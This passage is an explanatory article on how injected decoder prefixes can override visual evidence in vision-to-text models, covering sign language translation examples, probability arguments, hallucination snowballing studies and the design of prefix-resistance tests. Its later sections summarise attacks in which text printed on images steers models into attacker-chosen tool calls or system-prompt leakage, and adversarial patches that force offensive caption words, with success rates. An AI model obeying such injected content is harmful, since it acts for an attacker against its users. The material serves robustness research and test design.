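# Injected decoder prefixes that override visual evidence: testing vision-to-text models and comparing their resistance

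## How a vision-to-text model writes, and what an injected prefix is

A vision-to-text model is a neural network that takes an image or video and produces text. Examples include captioning programs, document readers, chatbots that accept photographs, and systems that turn sign language into written sentences. Most of them write from left to right, one small unit at a time, and each new unit depends on the visual input and the text already in the output. Normally the model produces all of that text itself, but whoever runs the software can supply the first few words. The computation from there is the same as if the model had generated them.

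An output's prefix is the tokens at its start, on which every later token depends. An injected prefix is one that the model did not generate itself. It becomes a problem when it conflicts with the visual evidence, meaning the information in the image or video that is relevant to what the model should write.

### From pixels to tokens

The small units, called tokens, are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them.

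The first part of the model, the visual encoder, converts pixels into a list of vectors (rows of numbers) that the later parts can compute with. It usually divides a still image into small squares called patches. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896-by-896-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, and the model then pools the resulting 4,096 vectors into 256. *Neural Sign Language Translation* (Camgoz, Hadfield and colleagues, 2018), the first paper to tackle translation from sign language video to text, handles video by computing one vector per frame and passing the sequence through a second network that captures change over time. Matching each frame to a word would not work, because a sign video has far more frames than its translation has words, and the signs often come in a different order from the words.

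The decoder does the writing. At every step it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, given the encoder's vectors and the output so far. The link between the two halves is attention. Camgoz and colleagues compare the decoder's current state $h_t$ with every encoder vector $o_n$, turn the scores into weights that sum to one, and pass the weighted sum $c_t$ to the decoder:

$$c_t=\sum_n \gamma_{t,n}\,o_n,\qquad \gamma_{t,n}=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{score}(h_t,o_n))}{\sum_m \exp(\mathrm{score}(h_t,o_m))}$$

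Attention from a decoder to a separate encoder is usually called cross-attention. Newer models repeat it in many layers. The weights in the formula depend on $h_t$, which depends on the words already in the output. A different prefix therefore changes the text side of the calculation and can also change which parts of the video the decoder draws on.

### Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models

An encoder-decoder model handles the visual input in one stack of layers and the output text in another. A decoder-only model has a single stack. It puts image vectors and text tokens into one sequence and generates the answer by continuing it.

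*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) uses the decoder-only Gemma 3 and the encoder-decoder T5Gemma 2, a convenient pair because T5Gemma 2's developers started from Gemma 3's weights. Both models convert an image into 256 visual tokens. In Gemma 3 these tokens sit in the prompt. They can draw on one another, but every position can otherwise draw only on what precedes it, so the image tokens cannot take account of a question that follows them. In T5Gemma 2 the encoder processes the image and the question together, so each can influence the other before the decoder writes anything.

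The designs also differ in whether attention to the output's own words reduces attention to the image. When cross-attention has its own layer, the attention weights over the encoder's vectors sum to one regardless of the output's length. In a decoder-only model, text and image share one set of attention weights, so more weight on the words already written leaves less for the image. T5Gemma 2 is a hybrid in this respect because its "merged attention" normalises the weights over earlier decoder states and encoder states together. Separate cross-attention does not necessarily protect a model from a misleading prefix, since later layers can still give the visual summary very little influence.

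### The factorisation, and where a prefix enters it

Both designs compute the same kind of product. Write $x$ for the visual input and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_U)$ for an output of $U$ tokens. Then

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{U}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. As mathematics this is only the chain rule of probability, and it assumes nothing about language or vision. But every factor has $y_{<t}$ behind the bar, and the formula is indifferent to where those tokens came from.

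The model does not generate some of the tokens in its prefix. Camgoz and colleagues begin every output with a start-of-sentence token at position zero. This token is the same for every video, so it carries no information about any of them.

*NVIDIA Nemotron-Parse 1.1* (2025) describes a document reader whose decoder starts from three task tokens: one sets the text format, one turns bounding boxes on or off, and one turns class labels such as "title" or "footnote" on or off. In the paper's formula, these tokens occupy the first $P$ positions, and the generated output starts at $P+1$. The model learns to follow the tokens because each training page is paired with ones that match its annotations. A task token is in effect a prefix that the designers intended, and it works through the same $y_{<t}$ as an injected prefix.

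A forced prefix goes one step further along and occupies the positions where the answer's own words belong. If someone fixes the first $k$ tokens as $a_1,\dots,a_k$, the model computes only the remainder:

$$p(y_{k+1},\dots,y_U\mid x,\,a_{1:k})=\prod_{t=k+1}^{U}p(y_t\mid x,\,a_{1:k},\,y_{k+1:t-1})$$

The product now starts at $k+1$, so it omits the factors for the first $k$ positions, which would have measured how badly the prefix fits the video. Suppose (the number is invented) that for some night-time forecast a model gives the opening "during the day" a probability of one in a thousand. Without intervention, it would almost never produce those words. Once they are injected, their low probability is no longer part of the calculation, and each later token only has to be probable given them. Every remaining factor is still conditioned on the video $x$, though, so the continuation can in principle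 return to what the video shows.

The formula gives probabilities, and a decoding rule turns them into one sentence. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and never revises it. It takes little compute, but an early choice can lead to a sentence whose later words are all improbable.

Beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial outputs at each step and returns the best complete one (here $k$ is the beam width, not the prefix length). It can drop an opening that was probable at first but led to improbable continuations, but it can't drop an injected prefix because every candidate begins with it.

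### Prompts, text in the image and altered pixels

*Grounding or Guessing?* (Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) is the central study of injected prefixes in sign language translation. Its test injects a decoder prefix, which the paper calls "prompt injection". The name can be confusing because security researchers mostly use it for instructions that an attacker hides in material a system processes, such as a web page or an e-mail.

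For a chatbot that accepts an image $x$ and a question $q$, *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes each factor as $p(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})$. This notation helps to keep the cases apart because each intervention has its own place in it.

| Intervention | What it changes | Where the output's first word comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading user prompt | $q$ | The model |
| Text visible in the image | $x$ | The model |
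| Altered pixels | $x$ | The model |
| Injected prefix | $y_{<t}$ | Someone or something else |

If a user asks "why is it raining in this picture?" about a picture of a dry street, the question contains a false premise, but the model can still begin its answer with a correction. With an injected prefix, it can't, because the start of the answer has already been written.

Text on a shop sign or a slide is different again, because it is part of the scene. A model that reports it accurately is working correctly, and a problem arises only when the model treats the text as an instruction.

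Wang and colleagues compute changes to an image, too small for a person to see, that push a model toward a chosen reply. With InternVL-2.5, one of their three test models, the altered images produced the chosen reply, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", at a success rate of 0.957, even when the questions had nothing to do with the image.

Changing the image can also produce a prefix. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) print an instruction on the image to begin the response with a given string. In their test with malicious tool calls (commands that an AI agent sends to other software), spelling out the exact response raised the average success rate of a single attempt from 8.7 to 31.7 per cent. When the attack works, the model generates the opening words itself, and they condition the rest of the response just as a forced prefix would. However, printing the instruction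 changes $x$ as well as $y_{<t}$, so it is hard to tell whether a false continuation came from the opening words or the altered image. Forcing the prefix directly leaves $x$ and $q$ unchanged.

### Sign language translation

Sign language translation shows the conflict between prefix and picture unusually clearly. The input is a video of a person signing, and the output is a sentence in a language such as German or Chinese. The video is an utterance in a language with its own vocabulary and grammar, and the output has to translate it, whereas two good captions of a picture can mention different things. Hamidullah and colleagues define a hallucination in this setting as the generation of content tokens that the signed video does not support, and they point out that any such token is a translation error. The output can also be checked against a reference translation, which an ordinary photograph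 does not have.

Many systems use glosses as an intermediate step. A gloss is a written label for a single sign, usually the base form of a spoken-language word in capitals. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (Müller, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Swiss German Sign Language: KINDER FREUEN WARUM FERIEN NÄHER-KOMMEN, or "children rejoice why holidays approaching". The translation is "The children are happy because the holidays are approaching." The glosses keep the order of the signs, and "why" appears where German and English would use "because".

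Gloss-based training uses these labels along with the videos and finished sentences. *SignGPT* (2026) describes the conventional pipeline, in which a recognition model predicts the glosses from the video and a language model then translates them. Other systems add gloss recognition as an auxiliary part of the network. Gloss-free training uses only videos paired with sentences, without labels showing which movement corresponds to which word.

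In 2018, Camgoz and colleagues scored 9.58 on BLEU-4 when they translated directly from the video frames and 18.13 when they went through glosses. BLEU-4 measures overlap with the reference translation in runs of up to four words. Glosses are expensive because expert linguists have to write them. Müller and colleagues note that a string of glosses can also lose facial and bodily cues and the use of space, and that signers do not generally read or write glosses in daily life. More recent work has therefore moved toward gloss-free models, many of which connect a video encoder to a large pretrained language model.

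Most of the evidence on prefixes in this field comes from two datasets. One is PHOENIX-2014T, which consists of German weather forecasts. According to *RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather 2014 T* (Koller, 2017), the clips come from 386 editions of the news and weather that the television station PHOENIX broadcast with sign language interpretation between 2009 and 2011. Camgoz and colleagues count 8,257 segments, 9 signers, 1,066 different signs and 2,887 different German words. The vocabulary is small, and the same few phrases about wind, showers and cloud recur often. The German text is lowercase and has no punctuation.

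CSL-Daily is a Chinese Sign Language dataset covering everyday subjects such as shopping, school and medical care. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) recorded its 20,654 videos with ten native signers from the deaf community for *Improving Sign Language Translation with Monolingual Data by Sign Back-Translation*. Both datasets have glosses and translations, so researchers can train either kind of model on them.

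The reference texts in CSL-Daily and PHOENIX-2014T were produced differently, which affects how far one can trust them. For CSL-Daily, the text existed first, and the signers were told to convey its content as fully as possible. For PHOENIX-2014T, the German text is what the newsreader said on air while interpreters signed live. Müller and colleagues report that the interpreters, working at speed, sometimes left out information, so a German reference can contain a detail that nobody signed.

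One PHOENIX-2014T item shows what an injected prefix can do. The reference begins "regen und schnee lassen an den alpen in der nacht nach" (rain and snow ease over the Alps during the night). Hamidullah and colleagues forced the output of SpaMo, a gloss-free translator that uses the encoder-decoder language model T5, to start with "am tag" (during the day). Under beam search, the output was "am tag lässt der regen und schneefall an den alpen nach", followed by some rain in the east and north and partly clear skies elsewhere. The output still has rain and snow easing over the Alps, but during the day instead of at night.

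The output is grammatically correct. German puts the finite verb second in a main clause, and SpaMo placed "lässt" directly after the injected words, followed by the subject, whereas the reference starts with the subject. The output also keeps much of the forecast, including the Alps and the easing of the rain and snow. A reader who had only the German text would have no reason to suspect that its opening words were injected.

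This is one of eighteen examples that Hamidullah and colleagues print from a gloss-free and a gloss-based translator. They do not print a clean run, a decoding of the same video with no injected prefix, so it is unclear whether SpaMo would have written "in der nacht" anyway. The evidence that the signer mentioned the night is the newsreader's sentence, which is probably right, but only someone who knows German Sign Language and watches the clip could confirm it.

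## Why a few words can outweigh what the model sees

After a prefix is injected, the decoder still uses the video, but it also uses the preceding words to predict the next one. If those words favor a false word strongly enough, that word can be the most probable even though the video is evidence against it.

### Weighing the prefix against the video

Let $x$ be the video, as before, $c$ the prefix and $y$ a possible next word. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior expectation with new evidence, gives

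$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p(y\mid c)\,p(x\mid y,c)$$

Here $p(y\mid c)$ is the language prior, the probability of the word given the preceding words alone, and $p(x\mid y,c)$ measures how well the video fits the word. The symbol $\propto$ leaves out a factor that is the same for every candidate word. It disappears when one compares two candidates:

$$\frac{p(\text{night}\mid x,c)}{p(\text{afternoon}\mid x,c)}=\frac{p(\text{night}\mid c)}{p(\text{afternoon}\mid c)}\times\frac{p(x\mid\text{night},c)}{p(x\mid\text{afternoon},c)}$$

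Suppose, using invented numbers, that "night" and "afternoon" are the only two candidates and the video favours "night" by 8 to 1. If the preceding words favour neither, "night" has a probability of 89 per cent. If an injected prefix favours "afternoon" by 20 to 1, the combined odds become 20 to 8, or 2.5 to 1, in favour of "afternoon", which gives it a probability of 71 per cent.

In this example, the video still cuts the lead of "afternoon" by a factor of eight, from the 20 to 1 it would be without the video. However, greedy decoding outputs only the most probable word, which is "afternoon" either way. A false word in the output therefore does not prove that the model ignored the video. This is one reason to look at log-probability margins (how much the true video raises or lowers a word's log probability) as well as the text.

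A prefix needs to favour the false word by more than 8 to 1 here, but the threshold is lower when the visual evidence is weaker. If the signing is blurred and the video favours "night" by only 2 to 1, a prefix that favours "afternoon" by 3 to 1 is enough. The threshold also varies from word to word. Hamidullah and colleagues found that content words such as "freundlich" (pleasant, of weather) depended strongly on the video, while function words such as articles depended mostly on the preceding text. Relying on the preceding text is usually harmless for articles, since grammar determines most of them.

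The same study contains a real case similar to the invented one. For the Alpine forecast, whose reference has "in der nacht" (in the night), the researchers also forced SpaMo to start with "ab den" (from the). Under beam search it wrote "ab den nachmittagsstunden lässt der regen oder schnee an den alpen nach", which means that rain or snow eases in the Alps from the afternoon on. "Ab den" contains nothing false, but it needs a plural noun here. The ordinary word for night, "nacht", is singular and doesn't fit, while "nachmittagsstunden" (afternoon hours) does. "Nachtstunden" (night hours) would also have fitted. The paper does not give the actual probabilities of these words.

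"Am tag" (during the day) works a little differently because the prefix itself contains the false claim, and the video's evidence against it no longer counts. The model can mention the night only in a continuation such as "und in der nacht" (and during the night), which may have a low prior.

The calculation also assumes that the video favors "night" by 8 to 1 whatever the prefix is. In a real decoder this ratio may change, since the prefix also affects attention to the video. A prefix could both raise the prior for "afternoon" and weaken the evidence for "night".

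### What training leaves open

Bayes' rule describes how probabilities have to fit together. It does not predict which probabilities a trained network will compute after a prefix that contradicts its input, because training barely constrains them. Training adjusts the network to minimise

$$L=-\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

over pairs of a video $x$ and its reference translation $y$. Each $y_{<t}$ in this sum is the beginning of the reference for that same video. A false prefix almost never occurs there, so what the model does after one has almost no effect on $L$.

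A tiny shift in probability can change which word is most likely to follow an injected prefix. For example, given a night-time video, a model might assign a probability of 4 in ten million to an output that starts with some false prefix and continues with "night", and 10 in ten million to one that starts the same way and continues with "afternoon". Once someone injects the prefix, only the ratio matters, so "afternoon" is 2.5 times as likely as "night". In a model with the two figures swapped, "night" would be 2.5 times as likely, although only 6 ten-millionths of the probability would have moved, which is too little to distinguish the two models using a dataset the size of PHOENIX-2014T.

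Two models can have the same training loss and translation scores and still behave in opposite ways after a false prefix. One may continue as though the prefix were true, while the other goes back to translating what the video shows, perhaps producing an ungrammatical sentence. The behaviour depends on how each network generalises from the prefixes in its training data.

Many models will likely continue as though the prefix were true. In training, the preceding words came from someone who knew the content of the forecast, so they were informative about the video and worth relying on. Every training sentence also gives practice in prefix integration, that is, writing something that fits the preceding words grammatically, but almost none gives practice in recovering from a false start. And a pretrained language model such as T5 has learned how sentences usually continue before it receives any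 video. These reasons don't establish what a particular model will do, which has to be tested by running it.

### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

The usual way to train such a decoder is teacher forcing. At each position, the model receives the correct preceding words from the reference, regardless of what it would have written itself. If it gives "am tag" a high probability at the start of a night-time forecast, the loss penalises that error, but the next position still follows the reference's opening instead of "am tag". This is efficient because all positions in a sentence can be processed at once, but the model is never trained to continue a sentence after a mistake.

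Exposure bias is a model's weakness when the preceding words are wrong. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, describe it as a mismatch between training, where the preceding words are correct, and testing, where they may be wrong. An injected prefix can make this mismatch much larger than usual, because a model's own mistakes are at least words it gave a fairly high probability, whereas another person or program can supply words the model would practically never have generated.

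Before 2020, researchers disagreed about how serious this problem was. Voita and colleagues cite two machine translation studies, from 2017 and 2018, in which the decoder could ignore the source sentence and produce merely plausible text. They also cite work from 2019 in which a language model recovered from an artificially distorted history. Nobody had yet directly measured how much the source and the prefix each contributed to a prediction.

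### Source and prefix shares in text translation

Voita and colleagues made that measurement for English-to-French translation. Their models had no visual input, so the results are historical background for vision-to-text models, not direct evidence about them. However, like SpaMo, they were encoder-decoder models.

Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the model's most probable next token. It works backwards through the network and divides that score at each layer among the units that contributed to it, in proportion to their contributions. The total stays constant throughout. In the decoder, part of it passes through cross-attention to the encoder and from there to the source words. When the calculation reaches the input, every source token and every earlier output token has a share of the prediction. With $R_t$ for the shares at step $t$,

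$$R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{prefix})=1$$

At the first step, the source's share is 100% because there are no earlier words. The researchers averaged the shares over sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Within each set, they used pairs with the same source length and the same target length, for instance 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens, so that they could compare the shares position by position.

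The researchers supplied three kinds of prefix: the reference translation, the model's own translation, and a random sentence from another item in the set. The random sentences were fluent French but unrelated to the source.

With reference prefixes, the source's share of influence fell as the sentence grew longer. The source kept a larger share when the prefixes were the model's own translations, perhaps because these are simpler than the references and stay closer to the source's word order. With random prefixes, the source's share dropped sharply at every position, even when the prefix was one token long. The remaining source influence was also spread widely over the sentence instead of concentrated on a few relevant words.

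The one-token result is the most relevant to injected prefixes, since "am tag" and "ab den" are also very short. But the comparison is limited because a random sentence is wrong about nearly everything, while "am tag" is a common opening that is wrong about one detail. The measure also describes the influence on whichever token the model ranks first, whether or not that token is correct. A smaller source share makes unsupported words more likely but does not show how many appear.

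Models trained with a method designed to remove exposure bias relied more on the source after random prefixes. Models trained on more sentence pairs, from 1 million to 30 million, also relied more on the source, although the researchers showed this only with reference and model-generated prefixes. Sign language datasets are far smaller. Pretraining on text does not obviously make up for that, because it adds examples of how sentences continue but not of how they relate to a video.

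Later work on text translation studied the same question with other methods. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) adds random noise to the vectors that represent the source words, leaves the prefix alone, and measures how much the probability of the next token varies. It then adds noise to the prefix and leaves the source alone. This gives separate sensitivities to the source and the prefix, which do not have to sum to one. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) also interprets translation models in terms of source and target. No one appears to have repeated the random-prefix experiment with images or video. For vision-to-text models, the closest evidence comes from experiments that plant an error in the text and then ask about the picture.

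### How an early error spreads

Once a false word is in the output, it becomes part of the prefix for the next word. Suppose the model has produced "afternoon" and must now choose between "sun" and "stars". The video still favours "stars" by 8 to 1, but in a sentence about the afternoon the preceding words might favour "sun" by 100 to 1. The combined odds are then 12.5 to 1 in favour of "sun". The probability of the correct word is only 7 per cent, down from 29 per cent at the earlier step.

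An error need not spread through the whole output. SpaMo's outputs still describe rain and snow easing over the Alps, probably because the time of day has little bearing on where it snows, so the prefix did not conflict with the video on those words.

Researchers who study chatbots that accept images call the spread of an early error hallucination snowballing. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests for it with 4,973 questions about photographs. In each conversation, the user first asks for a description of the picture and receives one with a planted error. ChatGPT wrote these descriptions, and the researchers inserted them as if they were the tested model's own replies. The user then asks a question on which the picture and the false description conflict.

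The researchers compared this with three other conditions. In the first, the model answered the question with no earlier conversation. In the second, the earlier description was accurate, and in the third, the earlier exchange was unrelated to the picture's content. They also calculated a flip rate, which is the share of a model's correct answers in the first condition that changed to the planted false answer after the false description. The table shows percentages for four of the models when the user asked for a single word or phrase.

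| Model | Correct, question alone | Correct after irrelevant exchange | Correct after accurate description | Correct after false description | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 71.2 | 65.4 | 89.3 | 15.0 | 78.2 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 74.7 | 93.2 | 2.6 | 93.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62.1 | 56.5 | 75.4 | 21.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4V | 60.5 | not given | not given | 52.0 | 23.3 |

Every open-source model lost at least 31 percentage points after the false description. Without the request for a short answer, the smallest loss was about 20 points. The length of the conversation cannot explain much of the loss, since an irrelevant exchange caused a loss of only a few points. A larger language model did not clearly help. LLaVA-1.5 did about as well with 13 billion parameters as with 7 billion. GPT-4V was much less affected, and its replies sometimes corrected the earlier error.

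ChatGPT's descriptions may not resemble models' own mistakes, but in a preliminary study, Zhong and colleagues used hallucinations that GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 had generated. On questions that the models could answer correctly when asked alone, more than 59 per cent of their answers repeated the earlier hallucination.

These rates do not carry over to injected prefixes. The planted error was in an earlier turn of the conversation, so the model could begin its answer with any word, including the right one. But the error also came with a whole description written to support it, far more text than "am tag". The models also date from around 2023. The experiment does show that false text can displace an answer that the same model gives correctly from the picture alone.

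A newer test, *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem persists. It uses 4,992 six-turn conversations in which the user introduces a false premise in the third turn. Accuracy collapses in turns three to five, then recovers significantly in the sixth, when the user asks the model to look closely at the image again. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the accumulated text had suppressed the visual evidence but not erased it. This fits the Bayes calculation, in which the video still counts against "afternoon" after the prefix has made it the more probable word.

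But a request to look again is also a hint that something was wrong, and a model might change its answer for that reason alone. Zhong and colleagues had less success with a plainer request. When they told LLaVA-1.5 to answer "based on the given image", its accuracy after a false description fell slightly, from 15.0 to 13.4 per cent. The tests used different models and questions as well as different wording, so it is hard to say why the results differed. Such a reminder also can't be given to a sign language translation model halfway through a sentence.

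### Hallucinations with too little influence from earlier words

*Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models that describe images, hallucinated tokens tended to depend less on earlier output than correct ones did. This appears to be the opposite of the danger discussed so far, which is too much reliance on earlier text.

Their measure, saliency, combines two quantities. One is the attention weight $A$ that the current position gives to an earlier token. The other is the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to that weight, meaning how much a small change in the weight would change the model's error on the current token. Saliency is the size of their product:

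$$S=\left|A\odot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}\right|$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two tables of numbers entry by entry. An earlier token therefore has high saliency if the current position attends to it and the attention makes a difference.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the saliency of the immediately preceding output token for about 12,000 tokens that people had labelled as correct or hallucinated. In LLaVA-1.5, the mean was 0.472 for correct tokens and 0.193 for hallucinated ones. The gaps were similar in Qwen2-VL and InternVL. Depending on the model, 68 to 76 per cent of the tokens with the lowest saliency were hallucinations, but so were 18 to 28 per cent of those with the highest, so strong dependence on the preceding token did not guarantee accuracy.

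They also reduced the saliency of selected tokens in LLaVA-1.5 by 80 per cent, which raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 35.6 to 56.0 per cent. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it does not prove that ordinary hallucinations have the same cause, since weakening the connections inside a network could damage its output in many ways.

The finding does not contradict the results on false text. First, saliency measures the strength of an influence, whereas Voita and colleagues measure its share of the total. Suppose that the source and the prefix each have an influence of 0.5 on a correct token (the numbers are again invented), and that for a hallucinated token these fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The prefix's influence has dropped by more than half, yet its share has risen from 50 to 67 per cent. Second, the saliency formula takes the absolute value, so it does not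 distinguish an earlier word that supports the current token from one that counts against it.

The more important reason is that the preceding text was different. Zhang and colleagues studied descriptions that the models had written themselves, in which most earlier words were presumably correct. Such words carry information about the picture, so a model does worse when it relies on them less. The experiment by Zhong and colleagues shows that the effect of earlier text depends on whether it is true. An accurate description raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 18 points, and a false one lowered it by 56.

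The two lines of work could still lead to opposite advice. Zhang and colleagues reduce hallucinations by strengthening attention to the most recent output tokens. They tested this on LLaVA-1.5 alongside their companion method, which discards low-saliency candidates. A 15 per cent increase in attention lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 36.5 to 35.6 per cent, but doubling the attention raised it to 50.2 per cent, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects fell from 87.4 to 57.8 per cent. Too much of this attention can therefore do harm even when nobody has tampered with the text. After an injected prefix, the most recent tokens are the false ones, so even a modest increase might make content override more likely, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that case. In one of their examples, Qwen2-VL failed to recognise a traffic cone and gave a wrong answer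 with high saliency. If a model follows an injected prefix, its false words would probably have high saliency too.

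## Designing the test: who could set the first words, which prefixes to use, which controls to run

A test of prefix resistance has to set the first words of a model's output and leave everything else unchanged. Who controls the decoder determines how closely a tester can do that.

### Setting the first words directly

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can set the first words exactly. In Transformers, a Hugging Face software library that many researchers use, an encoder-decoder model receives the existing output tokens as an input called `decoder_input_ids`. The caller can choose the prefix by passing this input. According to Hugging Face's page for BART, an encoder-decoder language model, the model creates the input itself if the caller does not pass one.

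Two further settings each control a single token. According to Hugging Face's *Generation* reference page, `decoder_start_token_id` sets the token that decoding starts from, and `forced_bos_token_id` forces the first token after it. The second setting exists for multilingual models such as mBART, which need a target-language token in that position. It matters for sign language translation because TwoStream-SLT, the gloss-based translator that Hamidullah and colleagues tested, uses mBART.

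Through these settings, an ordinary fault can inject a prefix without an attacker. The library can load them from a configuration file stored with the model, so one wrong language code affects every output. A caller can also supply a list of start tokens, one for each item in a batch, and if the order is wrong, items get each other's languages. A document reader that starts from task tokens, such as Nemotron-Parse, has the same weakness. But a wrong language or task token contains no claim about the picture, so it is more likely to produce the wrong language or format than a false statement and needs a separate test.

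The provider of a commercial chatbot decides whether users can write the start of its answer, which is called prefilling. In October 2025, Anthropic still recommended prefilling for its Claude models, except when they used extended thinking (generating reasoning before the answer). Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026) reported that by April 2026, newer models such as Opus 4.7 no longer supported it. The newest models in September 2026 didn't support it either. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a request with a prefilled answer returns an error, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. Other providers have their own rules, which can also change between versions, so testers need to check the documentation for the exact model.

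An instruction in the system prompt is a poor substitute for a forced prefix because the model may not follow it. Thinking is also always on in Fable 5.1, so the model may have described the image in its reasoning before the visible answer starts. A clean test therefore needs a model the tester can run, usually one with published weights.

### Setting the first words through the image

Someone who controls only the image may still influence how the response begins. Chen and colleagues treat an attack through text in an image as a problem of controlling the response's first words. They tested this with 100 questions about document images. Each model had a tool and was told to call it only if the user's request required it. An attack succeeded if the model made exactly the call the attacker wanted, including the arguments.

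The rise from 8.7 to 31.7 per cent mentioned earlier is an average over six models. In the baseline, the text on the image described the attacker's goal in ordinary language instead of giving the exact response. The researchers then ran an automated search of up to 1,600 attempts per task. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model | Goal described | Exact response given | After automated search |
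|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 6 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 32 | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24 | 78 | 96 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 41 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1 | 29 | 85 |

Much of the average gain came from the three models with published weights, at the bottom of the table. GPT-5.5 resisted the exact response slightly better than it resisted the description. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from controlling the opening, because the exact response also supplied the tool's name and arguments, leaving the model less to work out. A useful control would print the same response on the image without asking the model to begin with it.

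A second experiment is closer to an injected prefix. The attacker wanted private information from the system prompt and didn't know the answer, so the basic method supplied only its opening and left the model to complete it. After the automated search, these attacks succeeded 95 per cent of the time on average. But some of the successful texts that Chen and colleagues list contain other kinds of request for the information, so this figure does not measure the effect of an opening alone. In all these tests, the image was part of the user's message; the researchers did not test images returned by a tool, where they expect the attack to work less well.

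An attacker can also change the caption without printing any text. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) altered 7 of the 577 patches that the captioning model BLIP divides an image into, about 1.2 per cent of the picture. The same alteration, applied to 50 photographs not used to create it, had reported average success rates of 94 per cent for harmless target words, 96 per cent for offensive words and 95 per cent for offensive slang.

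With three altered patches, the reported average success rates were between 46 and 61 per cent. These look too high, because the rates Parekh lists for individual words average 34 to 46 per cent. With seven patches, the individual rates average 93 to 95 per cent, close to the reported averages. The attack requires full access to the model's weights and was tested only on BLIP.

CaptionFool's results concern the content of a caption more than its opening. Its target sentences had the form "a picture of a" followed by the target word, but one successful example reads "a balloon with a heart on it". The success rate apparently counts captions that contain the target word, however they begin.

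Both attacks change the picture, so neither can measure how far a model follows a false prefix when the picture is intact. To measure that, the tester should force the prefix directly.

### Five kinds of prefix

The table gives one example prefix of each kind for the PHOENIX-2014T video of the Alpine forecast, in which rain and snow ease during the night. Only "am tag" comes from the published test.

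| Kind of prefix | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| True to the input | "in der nacht" (during the night) | The effect of forcing any opening at all |
| Neutral | "und" (and) | The effect of forcing a word that makes no claim |
| Plausible but false | "am tag" (during the day) | The effect of a fluent claim that the video contradicts |
| Ungrammatical | "am wird" (roughly "on the will") | The effect of a broken sentence with no false claim |
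| Names an absent entity | "gewitter" (thunderstorms) | Whether the model invents facts about something the video does not mention |

"In der nacht" and "am tag" make a good pair because both are time phrases normally followed by the finite verb, so they affect sentence structure in a similar way. If "am tag" leads to more errors in the rest of the forecast than "in der nacht", sentence structure is unlikely to be the reason. The match isn't perfect, as "in der nacht" is one word longer.

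Neutral prefixes are hard to find. "Ab den" makes no claim but, as noted earlier, rules out the usual word for night. "Und" is closer to neutral because it leaves the word order of a German main clause unchanged and can precede almost any forecast. Some PHOENIX-2014T references begin with it.

The ungrammatical prefix "am wird" tests whether a model makes mistakes after "am tag" because any unexpected opening disturbs it. It has the same first word as "am tag" but contains no information about the weather, and no continuation can make it grammatical. If it causes just as many errors about the time of day, the false claim in "am tag" is probably not the cause.

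"Gewitter" differs from "am tag" because the reference does not mention thunderstorms, whereas it explicitly states that the rain and snow ease at night. The model can still produce a true sentence by continuing that no thunderstorms are expected. If it writes that they are moving across the Alps, it adds a claim that the video does not support. For a photograph of an empty room, an equivalent opening would be "The dog".

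Whether a prefix is true depends on the input. "Am tag" is false for the Alpine forecast but would be true for a forecast about daytime temperatures. Testers should therefore label each pair of prefix and video as true or false before they run any model. For sign language, someone who knows the language should check the label against the clip.

### Common and rare openings

Weather forecasts often cover daytime conditions, and several PHOENIX-2014T references begin with "am tag" ("during the day"). A translator trained on them has been trained to continue this phrase, nearly always with a matching video. Injecting "am tag" into a night-time forecast therefore tests whether the video can override a familiar and usually reliable pattern.

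"Bei tageslicht" (in daylight) means almost the same as "am tag" but is probably much rarer in forecasts, so the model's language prior after it may be weaker or erratic. If the model writes a daytime forecast after "am tag" but goes back to describing the night after "bei tageslicht", it may be following a learned phrase more than the meaning of the words. If it writes a daytime forecast after both, that explanation is less likely. A test with only one of these openings can't distinguish the two cases.

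Testers can measure how common an opening is by counting it in the training sentences. They should also record how probable the model itself finds it for the video in question:

$$\log p(a_{1:k}\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(a_j\mid x,a_{<j})$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are the prefix tokens and $x$ is the video. A high value means the model might have produced the prefix without being forced to. If the model would have written "am tag" anyway, forcing it changes nothing, and any error in the output is an ordinary translation error.

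A common opening is more relevant to the mistakes that a model makes in normal use, and a rare one to outside interference.

### The controls

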